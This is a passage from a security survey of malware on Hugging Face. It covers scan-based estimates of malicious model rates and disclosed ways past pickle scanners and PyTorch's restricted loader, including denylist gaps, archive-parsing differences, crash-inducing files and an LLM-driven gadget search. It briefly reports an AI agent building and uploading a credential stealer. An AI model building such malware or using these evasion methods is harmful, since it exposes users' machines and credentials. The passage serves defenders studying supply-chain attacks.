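HiddenLayer does not say whether any of the hub's scanners flagged the repository. The scanners might have missed it because the harmful code was in an ordinary script, not a pickle, and the infostealer itself was never on the hub. The attackers could also replace the command on the text-sharing site at any time without changing the repository or triggering a new scan.

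### Campaigns that only use the hub for hosting

Other attackers use Hugging Face as free web space, with no model involved. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) covers JFrog's report of 3,501 Spaces, the hub's hosted app pages, that advertised fake game cheats and led visitors to an infostealer hosted elsewhere. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that Hugging Face disabled the Spaces. Satou's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (2026) describes a malicious npm package whose operator kept malware on the hub and stored stolen data in private datasets there.

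Such campaigns can make counts of malicious models misleading. The accounts behind the game cheats also had 201 model repositories, but some held only copies of the advertising pages and others were empty.

### Victims, frequency and motives

JFrog, ReversingLabs and HiddenLayer all published repository names and network addresses so that other researchers could check their findings. ReversingLabs and HiddenLayer also published file hashes. Hugging Face removed or blocked uploads in each case. This is solid evidence that people put working malware on the hub, and the reports explain how it runs. The discoveries have continued. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a credential stealer that an AI agent built and uploaded that November.

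None of the three reports gives a number of victims. Researchers who find a malicious repository can study its files but usually cannot see who ran them, because the stolen data or open connection goes to the attacker's server. The agent-built stealer instead sent its data to Hugging Face, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Download counts are a poor substitute for victim counts, even when nobody has inflated them. Düzgün (2026) based the victim count in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* on 2,428 downloads of five models, including the Mir2k and timdedid uploads. Some of those downloads may have come from scanners or from people who never opened the file, while a single download by a company could put the malware on many machines.

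Case reports cannot show how common malicious uploads are. Researchers find what their tools can recognise, and they have more reason to publish a new technique than another example of an old one. These three cases are also too few to show that attackers have moved from pickle files to scripts. Estimating the number of malicious models would require examining the whole hub, or a random sample of it, using the same definition of "malicious" throughout.

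Press coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is, because several articles may report the same discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* largely repeats HiddenLayer's account, and CyberScoop relied on ReversingLabs for its article about nullifAI. CyberScoop also described the payloads as web shells, which attackers install on web servers, but ReversingLabs had found reverse shells.

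The companies that find these uploads also profit from concern about them. JFrog ends its 2024 post by recommending its product for blocking malicious models, and ReversingLabs invites readers who still need pickle to contact it about its own product. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems. This interest can affect how a company presents the files, though it is no reason to doubt that they existed. JFrog, for example, says in its title that data scientists are under attack, but acknowledges in the text that researchers may have created its main examples.

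Some of the uploads came from security companies. In the 2024 post, JFrog identified `MustEr/m3e_biased` as a model that its team had uploaded to show that code could run without a warning on the hub. When JFrog announced its partnership with Hugging Face in March 2025, it cited another model from the `MustEr` account as a threat that existing scanners had underrated. It wrote that this model contained "clear malicious intent", although the code only opened the Windows calculator.

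JFrog had a fair technical point, since an attacker could replace the calculator with something harmful. A scanner should probably flag such a file, because it can't detect the uploader's intent. But anyone counting attacks from scanner results has to separate these demonstrations from real malware, or the total will include the security industry's own tests.

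## Hub-wide scans and how many malicious models they found

Two academic teams that scanned Hugging Face and checked their results by hand found 13 and 108 malicious models per 100,000. Security companies publish much larger totals, but most of these count models that could run code, whether or not anyone put malware in them.

### MalHug's scan of 705,991 repositories

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (*Models Are Codes*, 2024) built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The hub listed 760,999 models on 12 July 2024. The researchers excluded models with restricted access and analysed the other 705,991 repositories, of which 133,058 contained no model.

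MalHug lists a pickle's opcodes without running them, uses Fickling to turn the file into readable Python, and extracts any code that the file passes to a function. For Keras models, it decompiles the code in Lambda layers. It then applies taint analysis, which follows data through a program, for example from a function that reads system settings to one that sends data over the network. It also uses text patterns to find what this analysis can't label, such as shell commands. Experienced researchers then reviewed the suspicious code by hand.

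The first filter, a list of unsafe functions and components, produced 3,960 matches in models. Of these, 3,775 were `getattr`, and the researchers found no malicious use among them. The rest were 78 pickle imports that could run code or open a web browser, 72 Lambda layers, and 35 TensorFlow operations such as reading and writing files.

The team identified 91 malicious models, 76 based on pickle and 15 on Keras Lambda layers. Because 76 is so close to the number of pickle imports, 78, importing one of those functions probably meant a model was malicious in nearly every case, though a single file can produce several matches. A Lambda layer was much weaker evidence, since most were harmless.

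MalHug also checked datasets. At the time, a dataset could include a Python loading script that ran by default when someone loaded the data. Of 176,386 datasets, 6,578 had such a script, and nine of the scripts were malicious. That is about one script in 730, compared with one malicious model in about 7,800. One of the nine scripts stole passwords and cookies from Chrome, and another sent details of the computer and its running processes to an outside server. Hugging Face was already planning to require users' permission before these scripts could run.

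Some of the 91 models were proofs of concept rather than attacks. Zhao and colleagues, whose other categories include remote control and theft of sensitive information, say the proofs of concept posed no direct harm, but they do not state in the text how many there were. Ten of the models came from `star23`, the account behind `baller13` in the previous section. These were described as being for research, but their reverse shells connected to outside servers. To explain their decompiler, the researchers use an example from `MustEr`, the account where JFrog's team had uploaded a demonstration.

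### ModelTracer's 14 malicious files

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, researchers ran their dynamic scanner, ModelTracer, on 12,973 models. (Pradhan and colleagues give the number as 12,793, apparently swapping two digits.) They called a model malicious if it performed a dangerous operation, such as opening a network socket or running a command, without the user's knowledge and tried to affect the user.

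ModelTracer flagged 86 files. One researcher examined them by hand and a more experienced one reviewed the results. They dismissed 72 files that had only opened a socket on the local machine and closed it again, probably to test the network software. The other 14 did the following when loaded:

| What the file did | Files |
|---|---|
| Opened a reverse shell | 9 |
| Opened a web browser and printed a message | 3 |
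| Listed the files in a folder | 1 |
| Printed "pwnd!" | 1 |

The last five look like experiments with the technique, as the researchers suggest. Without them, the rate falls from 108 to 69 per 100,000.

Even 69 per 100,000 is about five times MalHug's rate, but it is based on very few files. All nine reverse shells used the same code with different addresses, and that code closely resembles the payload that Zhao and colleagues found in `star23/baller10`, so the two scans probably counted some of the same models. One busy uploader can greatly affect the rate in a sample of this size, and the study does not describe how the 12,973 models were chosen. Even if the sample were random, 14 finds would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 60 to 180 per 100,000.

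To check for missed malware, the researchers examined 383 random models by hand and found no malware. They concluded that ModelTracer had not missed any, but the sample was too small to support this. If 108 in 100,000 models were malicious, a random sample of 383 would contain none about two-thirds of the time.

In the same study, the researchers inserted their own harmless payload into 10,528 model files in formats they considered unsafe, and it ran in 96% of them. This figure measures how many of those files could carry a working payload, not how many already contained malware.

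### What the security companies count

By April 2025, Protect AI had run more than 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories. Its post about the first six months of the partnership reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Quoting 352,000 as the number of malicious models overstates even the company's count of flagged models almost sevenfold.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, collected 16,977 models from Protect AI's Insights DB as of January 2026. They do not explain why this is far below the earlier figure of 51,700. They may have left out models marked only as suspicious, and some of the earlier models may have disappeared.

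Nguyen and colleagues call these models "vulnerable", which is a better word than "malicious". One of them, the sentiment classifier `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 GitHub repositories. Protect AI flagged it because it could run code through pickle, but Nguyen and colleagues describe no payload. Of the flagged models, 22% appear in at least one GitHub project, which suggests that many of them are ordinary models that people use.

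JFrog has published several figures without saying how many models it scanned. JFrog's 96% false-positive figure for pickle scanning is believable because 98% of MalHug's matches in pickle files were harmless uses of `getattr`. However, JFrog did not state in its text how many models were marked unsafe, so readers cannot convert the remaining 4% into a number of malicious models.

JFrog also claimed to have found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified, according to the company announcement carried in DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*. Its main example was `zpbrent/transfo-xl`, which the hub had marked safe. Loading that model quietly downloads and loads a second one, `zpbrent/reuse`. This is a real gap in the other scanners, but Pradhan and colleagues show that the second model's payload only creates an empty file called "HACKED", so the example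 is almost certainly another demonstration.

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025. JFrog says they carried live payloads, including reverse shells, credential-stealing code, and system commands. This count is closer to the academic counts than to Protect AI's because JFrog reports payloads, not just risky formats. But "system commands" could include code that opens a calculator, which JFrog has called malicious before. The company does not say how many of the 495 were tests.

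### The rates side by side

The table divides each result by the number of models scanned. Protect AI and Nguyen et al. report only the number of flagged models, so their rates belong in a separate column from the rates of malicious models.

| Scan | Models scanned | Flagged | Judged malicious | Flagged per 100,000 | Malicious per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | 705,991 | 3,960 matches | 91 | 561 matches | 13 |
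| ModelTracer, 2024 | 12,973 | 86 | 14 | 663 | 108 |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.4 million | 51,700 | No figure | About 3,700 | Unknown |
| Nguyen and colleagues, January 2026 | At least 1.4 million | 16,977 | No figure | At most about 1,200 | Unknown |
| JFrog, 2025 | No figure | No figure | 495 | Unknown | About 35 |

JFrog's rate is the roughest because it treats the 1.4 million models added to the hub in 2025 as the number scanned and assumes that all 495 malicious models were among them.

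The counts vary mostly because some cover all flagged models and others only malicious ones. Protect AI flags any model that can run code, so its total includes many harmless models and is useless as an estimate of attacks. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* similarly warns that the hub marks some harmless models as dangerous and fails to mark some malicious ones.

The malicious rates are much closer together, and part of the remaining difference comes from the scans' different denominators. MalHug's rate would be 16 per 100,000 if it excluded empty repositories, and roughly 21 if it counted only pickle-based models. A scan that concentrates on risky formats will therefore report a higher rate than one that covers the whole hub, even if both find the same malware.

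Removing demonstrations, by contrast, would lower every malicious rate in the table, but only the ModelTracer study describes its finds in enough detail for a reader to do this. On the available evidence, somewhere between one model in 1,000 and one in 8,000 contains a payload that a reviewer would call malicious, and fewer contain one that would harm anybody. Hugging Face had 2.5 million models in 2026, according to Pradhan and colleagues, and at MalHug's rate about 320 of them would be malicious.

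### Did malicious uploads grow fivefold in a year?

Kellas and colleagues write that one study found a fivefold yearly increase in the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face. They cite Zhao and colleagues, whose text gives no such figure. It describes a "fluctuating but generally increasing trend" between March 2022 and June 2024, with the highest levels in the first two quarters of 2024. Kellas and colleagues may have calculated the increase from the paper's monthly chart.

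JFrog similarly claimed that malicious models increased 6.5 times in 2024, when people added more than a million models and datasets to the hub (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

More uploads could explain much of this increase. JFrog says the number of new models roughly quadrupled in 2024. If malicious uploads grew fivefold over the same period, their share of all uploads rose by only a quarter. If they grew 6.5-fold, as JFrog reports, their share rose by about 60%. The fivefold comparison is loose because MalHug's data stops halfway through 2024.

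Deletions could produce MalHug's rising trend even if attackers uploaded malware at a constant rate. People had two years to notice and remove a malicious model uploaded in mid-2022, but only a few weeks for one uploaded in June 2024, so the older models were more likely to be gone. More scanning cannot explain the trend, since one tool examined old and new models during the same three months. The counts are also small. MalHug found 100 malicious models and dataset scripts over 28 months, an average of fewer than four a month, and `star23` alone accounts for ten of them.

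JFrog's increase is harder to judge because the company may have improved its scanner or checked more models during 2024, and either would raise the count. In its 2026 report, JFrog describes Hugging Face as a new addition to its yearly counts of malicious packages and gives no 2024 total to compare with the 495. The number of malicious uploads has probably grown along with the hub, but there is only weak evidence that their share of all uploads has increased.

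### What the scans leave out

MalHug begins with a list of unsafe functions, so a payload that uses an unlisted one might never reach the later stages. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. They had seen no models with code disguised to avoid static analysis, but they could not rule them out. They may have seen none partly because their scan would miss a well-disguised model.

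The scans also skip entire file types. Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF and ONNX as secure and did not examine them, but JFrog's scanner looks for GGUF models that run code when they make a prediction. Neither MalHug nor ModelTracer checked launcher scripts like the one in the fake Privacy Filter repository, so both would have missed that attack. Scanning more repositories doesn't solve this by itself, even at the scale of Malspark's scan, which covered 3.27 million.

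The counts also leave out models that have already been removed. `baller423/goober2`, one of the best-documented malicious models, was gone from the hub months before MalHug's researchers collected their list in July 2024, so it could not appear in their results. The fake Privacy Filter was gone within about a day of HiddenLayer finding it. A low count can therefore mean that few people upload malware or that the hub removes it quickly.

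These rates also give every repository the same weight, whether nobody downloads it or it reaches thousands of machines, so they don't measure the chance that a user will load a malicious model. That risk is probably much lower than the table suggests for people who stick to well-known models from established organisations, and may be higher for people who try new uploads from unknown accounts.

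## Disclosed ways past pickle scanners

A pickle scanner can miss a payload because it does not recognise a callable as dangerous, or because it does not properly read the part of the file that holds the payload. Security researchers have published many examples of both, mostly in Picklescan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses.

Researchers usually report such a flaw privately and publish it once the maintainer has released a fix. It may then get a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score of up to 10.

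### Gaps in the denylist

Several of the disclosed flaws involve gadgets missing from a scanner's denylist. Many of these gadgets pass their input to a function that is on the list, but the scanner checks only the gadget's own name.

In *Bypassing picklescan*, the software security company Sonatype describes a simple flaw it found in early 2025. Picklescan's denylist left out a tool for installing software packages, so a pickle could use the tool to download and install a malicious package. The flaw affected versions before 0.0.21, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025).

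JFrog found CVE-2025-10157, a flaw in how Picklescan checked imports against its denylist (*XRAY-720930*, 2025). Picklescan looked only for exact module names, so an entry for a module did not cover its submodules, whose names begin with the parent's name and a dot. The denylist included one module because it can start other programs, but a pickle could still start a program by calling a function from one of its submodules. JFrog said the scanner should treat every submodule of that module as dangerous.

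JFrog reported this flaw and two others on 29 June 2025, and Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed all three on 2 September, according to its *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). JFrog scored the submodule flaw 9.3 and wrote that it bypassed the check completely. But Picklescan still labelled the import "suspicious", though not "dangerous". A user who read the import list would have had some warning, but thousands of other models carry the same label.

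ModelScan's denylist has similar gaps. Kellas and colleagues made one file that wrote to disk through a standard library that ModelScan did not list. In a second file, the dangerous callable appeared to belong to a permitted module, and ModelScan did not check further. The dynamic scanner ModelTracer caught the second file, but only after the call had run. Kellas and colleagues reported both methods to the scanners' makers.

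More gaps came to light after JFrog's report. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (3 March 2026) lists at least seven standard Python modules that can run commands or code and that Picklescan 1.0.3 does not block. Averlon's fuller copy of the advisory adds that no version had ever blocked them. Another GitLab advisory, from December 2025, covers two other unblocked functions that attackers could combine, a gap that version 0.0.33 addressed.

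The most serious flaw of 2026 received the maximum severity score of 10. *PYSEC-2026-456* (2026), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes a standard library function that looks up other functions by name and was missing from Picklescan's denylist. An attacker could use it to call any function on the denylist. The dangerous function's name appeared only in the text that the pickle passed to a callable. Picklescan checks the names that a pickle imports but did not examine that text, so it reported no issues.

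Version 1.0.4 closed that gap and added the seven missing modules. The OSV entry recommends going further by inspecting arguments, treating unknown callables as dangerous, or switching to an allowlist, because other functions might work the same way.

### When the scanner and PyTorch read a file differently

JFrog points out that Picklescan has to interpret a file exactly as PyTorch would. PyTorch can load files that are quite damaged or irregular, and a scanner that is stricter or works differently may never reach the payload.

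In CVE-2025-10155, Picklescan and PyTorch handled the same file differently. Picklescan chose how to read a file by its extension. If a plain pickle had an extension normally used for PyTorch files, Picklescan tried to read it in PyTorch's format and failed. JFrog's *XRAY-720936* (2025) traces the flaw to Picklescan then returning an error without trying its ordinary pickle check. PyTorch identifies a file from its contents, so it loaded the same file normally.

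In CVE-2025-10156, a wrong checksum in a ZIP archive stopped Picklescan's whole scan. A checksum is a short number that software uses to detect damaged contents, and Python's standard ZIP library, which Picklescan uses, raises an error when the number is wrong. According to JFrog, PyTorch's developers turn this check off in their builds, so PyTorch still runs the pickle.

JFrog's *XRAY-720938* (2025) demonstrates the problem using `jinaai/jina-embeddings-v2-base-en`, a public text-embedding model whose archive has a wrong checksum. JFrog does not suggest that the model is malicious, so it is risky to treat every damaged archive as an attack. JFrog instead wanted Picklescan to warn about the checksum and scan whatever it could still read.

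The other three of Sonatype's four findings also come from differences in how the two programs read an archive:

- Picklescan used file endings to decide which files inside the archive were pickles. PyTorch could load a second pickle with an unusual ending that Picklescan had skipped (CVE-2025-1889).
- A ZIP archive records each file's name in two places. When the names disagreed, Picklescan stopped with an error, while PyTorch loaded the model (CVE-2025-1944).
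- Changes to certain settings in the ZIP headers made Picklescan miss a malicious pickle that PyTorch could still load (CVE-2025-1945).

According to Safety's *Picklescan*, version 0.0.22 fixed the first of these and 0.0.23 fixed the other two. Sonatype, and later JFrog, thanked the maintainer for acting promptly, though the three flaws JFrog reported took 65 days to fix.

Several of these files make the scan fail instead of returning a clean result. Picklescan's page on PyPI lists separate exit codes for a scan that found nothing, a scan that found malware and a scan that failed. If a company's software lets files through after a failed scan, an attacker only has to make the scan fail. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. That seems sensible for a company, which can investigate the few models it needs, but a public hub with the same rule would remove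 harmless models with damaged archives.

### Loading paths that scanners did not cover

Sonatype and JFrog each reported a few flaws. Tong Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, searched systematically for such flaws. Their August 2025 paper, *The Art of Hide and Seek*, presents PickleCloak, a framework that searches machine-learning libraries for code paths that load pickle data and for usable gadgets.

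The researchers began with the model formats in Protect AI's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. They used CodeQL, a program for analysing source code, to check whether each library's official loading functions ended in a call to pickle. Then they read the code by hand and built test files to confirm that each path worked. They found 22 loading paths in five frameworks: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building AI models.

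To see which paths the scanners covered, the researchers put the same obvious payload, a direct call to run an operating-system command, in each type of file. They tested Picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, Hugging Face's own Picklescan service and Protect AI's scanner on the hub. (The next year, Pradhan and colleagues tested newer versions.) All four scanners missed the payload on 19 of the 22 paths. Protect AI's scanner did best but covered only three paths, and not all of them completely.

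The payload was easy to recognise, so a miss meant the scanner had not reached the pickle. Joblib, for example, can compress files in six ways, and the scanners did not recognise the compressed files. PyTorch can still open an old archive format that it stopped writing in version 1.6. Loaders keep such features for convenience or to read old files, and a scanner needs code to handle each one.

The 22 paths are less varied than the number suggests, because 12 of them are Joblib's six compression methods, counted once for Joblib files and again for Joblib files inside NeMo archives. A scanner that could open NeMo archives and undo Joblib's compression would cover 12 of the 19 missed paths. "Every scanner" refers to four scanners based on the work of two developers, since Hugging Face runs a version of Picklescan, and Protect AI makes both ModelScan and its own service on the hub. The researchers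 did not test JFrog's scanner.

The companies and maintainers disagreed about who should close the gaps:

| Who received the report | Response |
|---|---|
| Protect AI | Updated its online scanner for nested archives, Joblib compression and some gadgets, and paid $6,000 in bounties; more than 40 reports were still waiting for review |
| Keras | Changed the library in version 3.9.0 to close the path through a NumPy file |
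| TorchServe | Said that loading PyTorch files inside its archives was an intended feature |
| NVIDIA | Closed NeMo's path through Joblib, but put off a decision about its path through PyTorch for a year |

NVIDIA acknowledged the remaining NeMo problem but said it was "currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". NeMo also turns off PyTorch's restricted loader to keep working. Library maintainers have good reasons not to break their users' models, but scanners then have to handle every risky code path the maintainers keep.

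### Files that crash the scanner

The same researchers also looked for files that would make a scanner fail before it returned a result. They searched the code of the scanners and the libraries they use for places where an unusual input causes an error. For each one, they built a file that triggered the error and kept the case only if the model still loaded and ran its payload. The broken pickles in the nullifAI uploads had exploited the same kind of weakness.

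Liu and colleagues found nine cases, seven of which got past all four scanners. Six of the nine came from Python's ZIP library, which was also the source of the checksum flaw that JFrog reported. Of the other three, one affected only ModelScan and two affected both Picklescan and ModelScan.

One of the faults Picklescan and ModelScan shared was an off-by-one error. The opcode STACK_GLOBAL needs two strings, and the scanners searched backwards for them but skipped the first position in the file. If one of the strings was there, the scanner found only the other and stopped with an error. Python's pickle machine takes the strings from its stack, so it is unaffected. According to OSV's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), the error also affected Hugging Face's online scanner, and Picklescan 0.0.27 fixed it by including the missing position.

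The other shared fault involved a number that identifies older PyTorch files. Picklescan looked for that number written out in the opcodes, while PyTorch ran the pickle and used the number it returned. PyTorch could therefore accept a file in which Picklescan did not recognise the number. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (18 February 2026) lists Picklescan 1.0.3 as the first fixed version. The paper describing this case had been public for six months by then.

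Picklescan's main repairs over this period were as follows:

| Flaw | Made public | Cause | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1716 | 26 February 2025 | Missing denylist entry | 0.0.21 |
| CVE-2025-1889 | 3 March 2025 | Reliance on file endings inside archives | 0.0.22 |
| CVE-2025-1944 | Early 2025 | Error when an archive gives a file two names | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-1945 | 10 March 2025 | Different reading of ZIP settings | 0.0.23 |
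| GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr | 12 August 2025 | Counting mistake when reading opcodes | 0.0.27 |
| CVE-2025-10155 | September 2025 | Reliance on a model file's ending | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | September 2025 | Error at a wrong checksum | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10157 | September 2025 | Exact matching of module names | 0.0.31 |
| GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2 | 18 February 2026 | Different reading of an identifying number | 1.0.3 |
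| GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp | 3 March 2026 | At least seven missing modules | 1.0.4 |
| CVE-2026-3490 | 3 March 2026 | Missing function that can reach all the others | 1.0.4 |

Vulnerability databases repeat each other's entries, so counting entries would give a larger total. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39* (2026) described the last flaw in the table. OSV's *CVE-2026-3490* (2026) records that the flaw received its CVE number in June, and another OSV entry for it appeared twelve days later.

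### Has anyone used these methods?

The disclosures show that these attacks are possible, but none of the reports on the flaws in the table describes a criminal using one. In September 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated the checksum flaw "proof of concept", according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-10156*. CISA gave Sonatype's filename flaw the same rating, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-1944*. It has a separate category for flaws that attackers are actively using.

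This is weak evidence that attackers have ignored the flaws. A file that got past the scanners would have no warning on it, and researchers might not notice it for a long time. The nullifAI uploads apparently stayed on the hub for more than eight months.

Severity scores measure how much harm an attack could do, not how often such attacks happen. They are also inconsistent. Safety lists 6.5 for the filename flaw Sonatype disclosed and 9.8 for the ZIP settings flaw, although both let a malicious model past Picklescan.

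Hugging Face may still flag a file that evades Picklescan, because the hub runs other scanners and shows the most severe verdict. An attacker would have to evade all of them to get a clean label. JFrog calls Picklescan a "single point of failure", which may be true for a company that uses no other scanner but overstates the hub's dependence on it. The crash cases are more worrying for the hub because seven of them also evaded Protect AI's scanner.

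### Can a denylist ever be good enough?

A pickle can import any function installed on the victim's computer, and programmers keep writing new Python libraries, so no denylist can include every function that an attacker might misuse. But an attacker needs a function that the victim is likely to have installed, which leaves a much smaller set for the defender to worry about.

Liu and colleagues searched that smaller set, analysing Python's standard library and three packages that machine-learning users commonly have, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. PickleCloak first picked out functions that contained a risky call, then kept the 447 where the caller's input could reach it. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote test exploits for these candidates. The system ran each exploit and sent any error message back to the model for another attempt.

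The automated search produced 104 working gadgets, and the researchers found 29 more by hand. Of the 133, 68 could run arbitrary code, and most of the others could read or write files. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all. For Hugging Face's Picklescan, a "miss" meant that it listed the imports but did not flag any danger.

A defender could run PickleCloak's search and block everything it found, but the search discards some usable functions. When the researchers checked 150 discarded candidates, eight looked exploitable. At that rate, about 70 of the roughly 1,300 candidates discarded from just four libraries would be exploitable.

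Picklescan did not block all the gadgets that researchers had already published. At least two of the seven modules in the March 2026 advisory appear in PickleCloak's results from August 2025. A denylist can therefore miss much of what it could practically block, whatever its theoretical limits.

Repairs make attacks harder for people who copy old payloads, and the reverse shells found on the hub show that much of the known malware is copied. Repairs do less against someone willing to search for a new gadget, because the attacker needs only one that the scanner fails to block. In the clearest example, the flaw that scored 10, a single omission made all of Picklescan's other entries useless. A language model available in 2025 could already do most of the searching for new gadgets.

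JFrog accepts that denylists cannot detect new methods, but still prefers "a well-maintained blacklist" backed by a research team. It argues that strict allowlists delay projects and tempt developers to switch off the protection. JFrog has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but NeMo's developers did turn off PyTorch's restricted loader, which supports the point about developers.

Trail of Bits takes the opposite approach with Fickling, which uses an allowlist of imports. This list also needs maintenance. Users who know that a flagged file is safe can add its imports once, and the company keeps extending the list to reduce false positives. An allowlist is still safer for files from strangers, because a missing entry causes a false alarm that someone can correct, while a missing denylist entry lets the payload run unnoticed.

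*CVE-2026-14535*, published in July 2026 by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a bug that disabled the allowlist check in Fickling up to version 0.1.11. Another check marked every import as already reported, and the allowlist check skipped any import with that mark.

Fickling's denylist was also incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) reported several missing modules in January, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14534* (2026) reported three more in July. Fickling rated pickles that used those three modules as "likely safe".

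Switching to an allowlist would not fix the other weaknesses, because a scanner cannot check imports against the list if it fails to open the file. A restricted loader, by contrast, checks each callable while loading the file, so there is no second program that might read the file differently.

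## Controlled tests of scanners and restricted loaders

Two research teams have run scanners and restricted loaders on models they had already labeled as harmless or malicious. Such tests can show how many malicious files a tool misses, which a scan of the whole hub cannot. The results depend heavily on the choice of models. ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious files in one test and none in the other.

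Both teams also tested PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, which handles a pickle file very differently from a scanner.

### How the weights-only unpickler works

The weights-only unpickler is PyTorch's own version of the pickle machine. It reads the same kind of file but treats the risky opcodes more strictly. Debian's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, a copy of the source code from PyTorch 2.6, shows what it does with each of them:

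- **GLOBAL:** The loader joins the two strings into a full name and looks for it in a dictionary of permitted callables. If the name is there, the loader pushes the matching object onto the stack. Otherwise it stops with an error. It never imports a module.
- **REDUCE:** The loader checks again that the function on the stack is a permitted one, then calls it.
- **NEWOBJ and BUILD:** The loader creates or restores an object only if its type is permitted.
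- **STACK_GLOBAL, INST and OBJ:** The loader has no code for these opcodes, so it stops with an error.

The dictionary contains PyTorch's tensor types, its functions for rebuilding tensors, OrderedDict, and a few basic Python types such as sets and complex numbers. Users can add other callables, but four modules that give access to the operating system or Python's internals stay forbidden even if a user tries to add something from them.

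The loader therefore rejects a pickle with a reverse shell when it reaches the reference to the function that would start the shell, before that function can run. It also blocks gadgets that researchers haven't found yet, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing that a function is dangerous.

PyTorch has had this loader since version 1.13, in late 2022, but users first had to turn it on by setting `weights_only=True`. Version 2.4 began warning that this setting would become the default, which it did in the nightly test builds in November 2024 and then in version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, gave a recent example of the danger. An intern at ByteDance had attacked the company's large training runs, partly by putting code into saved models, so the untrusted file came from a colleague rather than a stranger on a model hub.

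Plain state dicts load as before under the new default. A file that stores a whole model object fails to load, and a file with NumPy arrays or unusual tensor types fails until the user permits the callables it needs. The error message, which PyTorch reproduces in its documentation, gives two remedies for people who trust the file's source. They can add the named callable to the allowlist, or they can set `weights_only=False`, which is quicker and will probably work but removes the protection completely and allows any code to run.

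The default also protects only programs that don't turn it off. The flair library and NVIDIA's NeMo both do, as described earlier, and Pradhan and colleagues report that Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO image-recognition models, does too. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, warns that PyTorch Lightning, a framework built on PyTorch, does not require weights-only loading either. Users can override such libraries by setting an environment variable that forces the restricted loader on everywhere, but models that need callables it doesn't allow will then fail to load.

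### Two flaws in the loader

Ji'an Zhou, credited with the discovery in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, found that a model file could run code even when PyTorch loaded it with `weights_only=True`. Zhou's report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's own security page had treated this option as safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected.

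The flaw was probably outside the allowlist. The fix appears to stop PyTorch's loading function from passing files to the separate TorchScript loader when the option is on. If so, a malicious file could bypass the restricted loader before the fix, much as the files in the previous section avoided scanners by using loading paths that the scanners did not cover.

Version 2.6 fixed this flaw and made the option the default. The flaw therefore affected only users of older versions who had turned the option on, as PyTorch recommended.

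Zhou also found the second flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes. The loader did not check that SETITEM, the opcode that stores a value under a key, was acting on a dictionary, or that the amount of data in the archive matched the amount the file declared. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. In the version 2.6 source code, the loader checks that APPEND acts on a list but has no similar check for SETITEM. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

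An allowlist controls which functions a file can call, but it can't prevent bugs in the code that carries out the permitted operations. PyTorch says it tries to prevent memory corruption but that some may still be possible, and that the loader does not protect against files designed to crash a program or exhaust its resources. In its current *torch.load* documentation, PyTorch still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source. Many people who use model hubs are less strict than this, but the two flaws show why PyTorch keeps the advice.

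### PickleBall's separate allowlists

The weights-only unpickler applies one default allowlist to every model, so it rejects harmless files from libraries that define their own classes. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues published in August 2025, instead analyses each library's source code to make an allowlist for that library. A harmless pickle needs only the callables that rebuild the model and its parts, so if the source code shows which ones those are, a loader can block all others.

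PickleBall makes two lists, one of callables that a file may import and a shorter one of callables that it may call. It builds them as follows:

1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class has a `__reduce__` method. If so, it adds the callable that the method returns to both lists, and puts the types of that callable's arguments in the queue.
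3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class itself to the import list. It then queues the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.
4. It repeats this until the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the process always ends.

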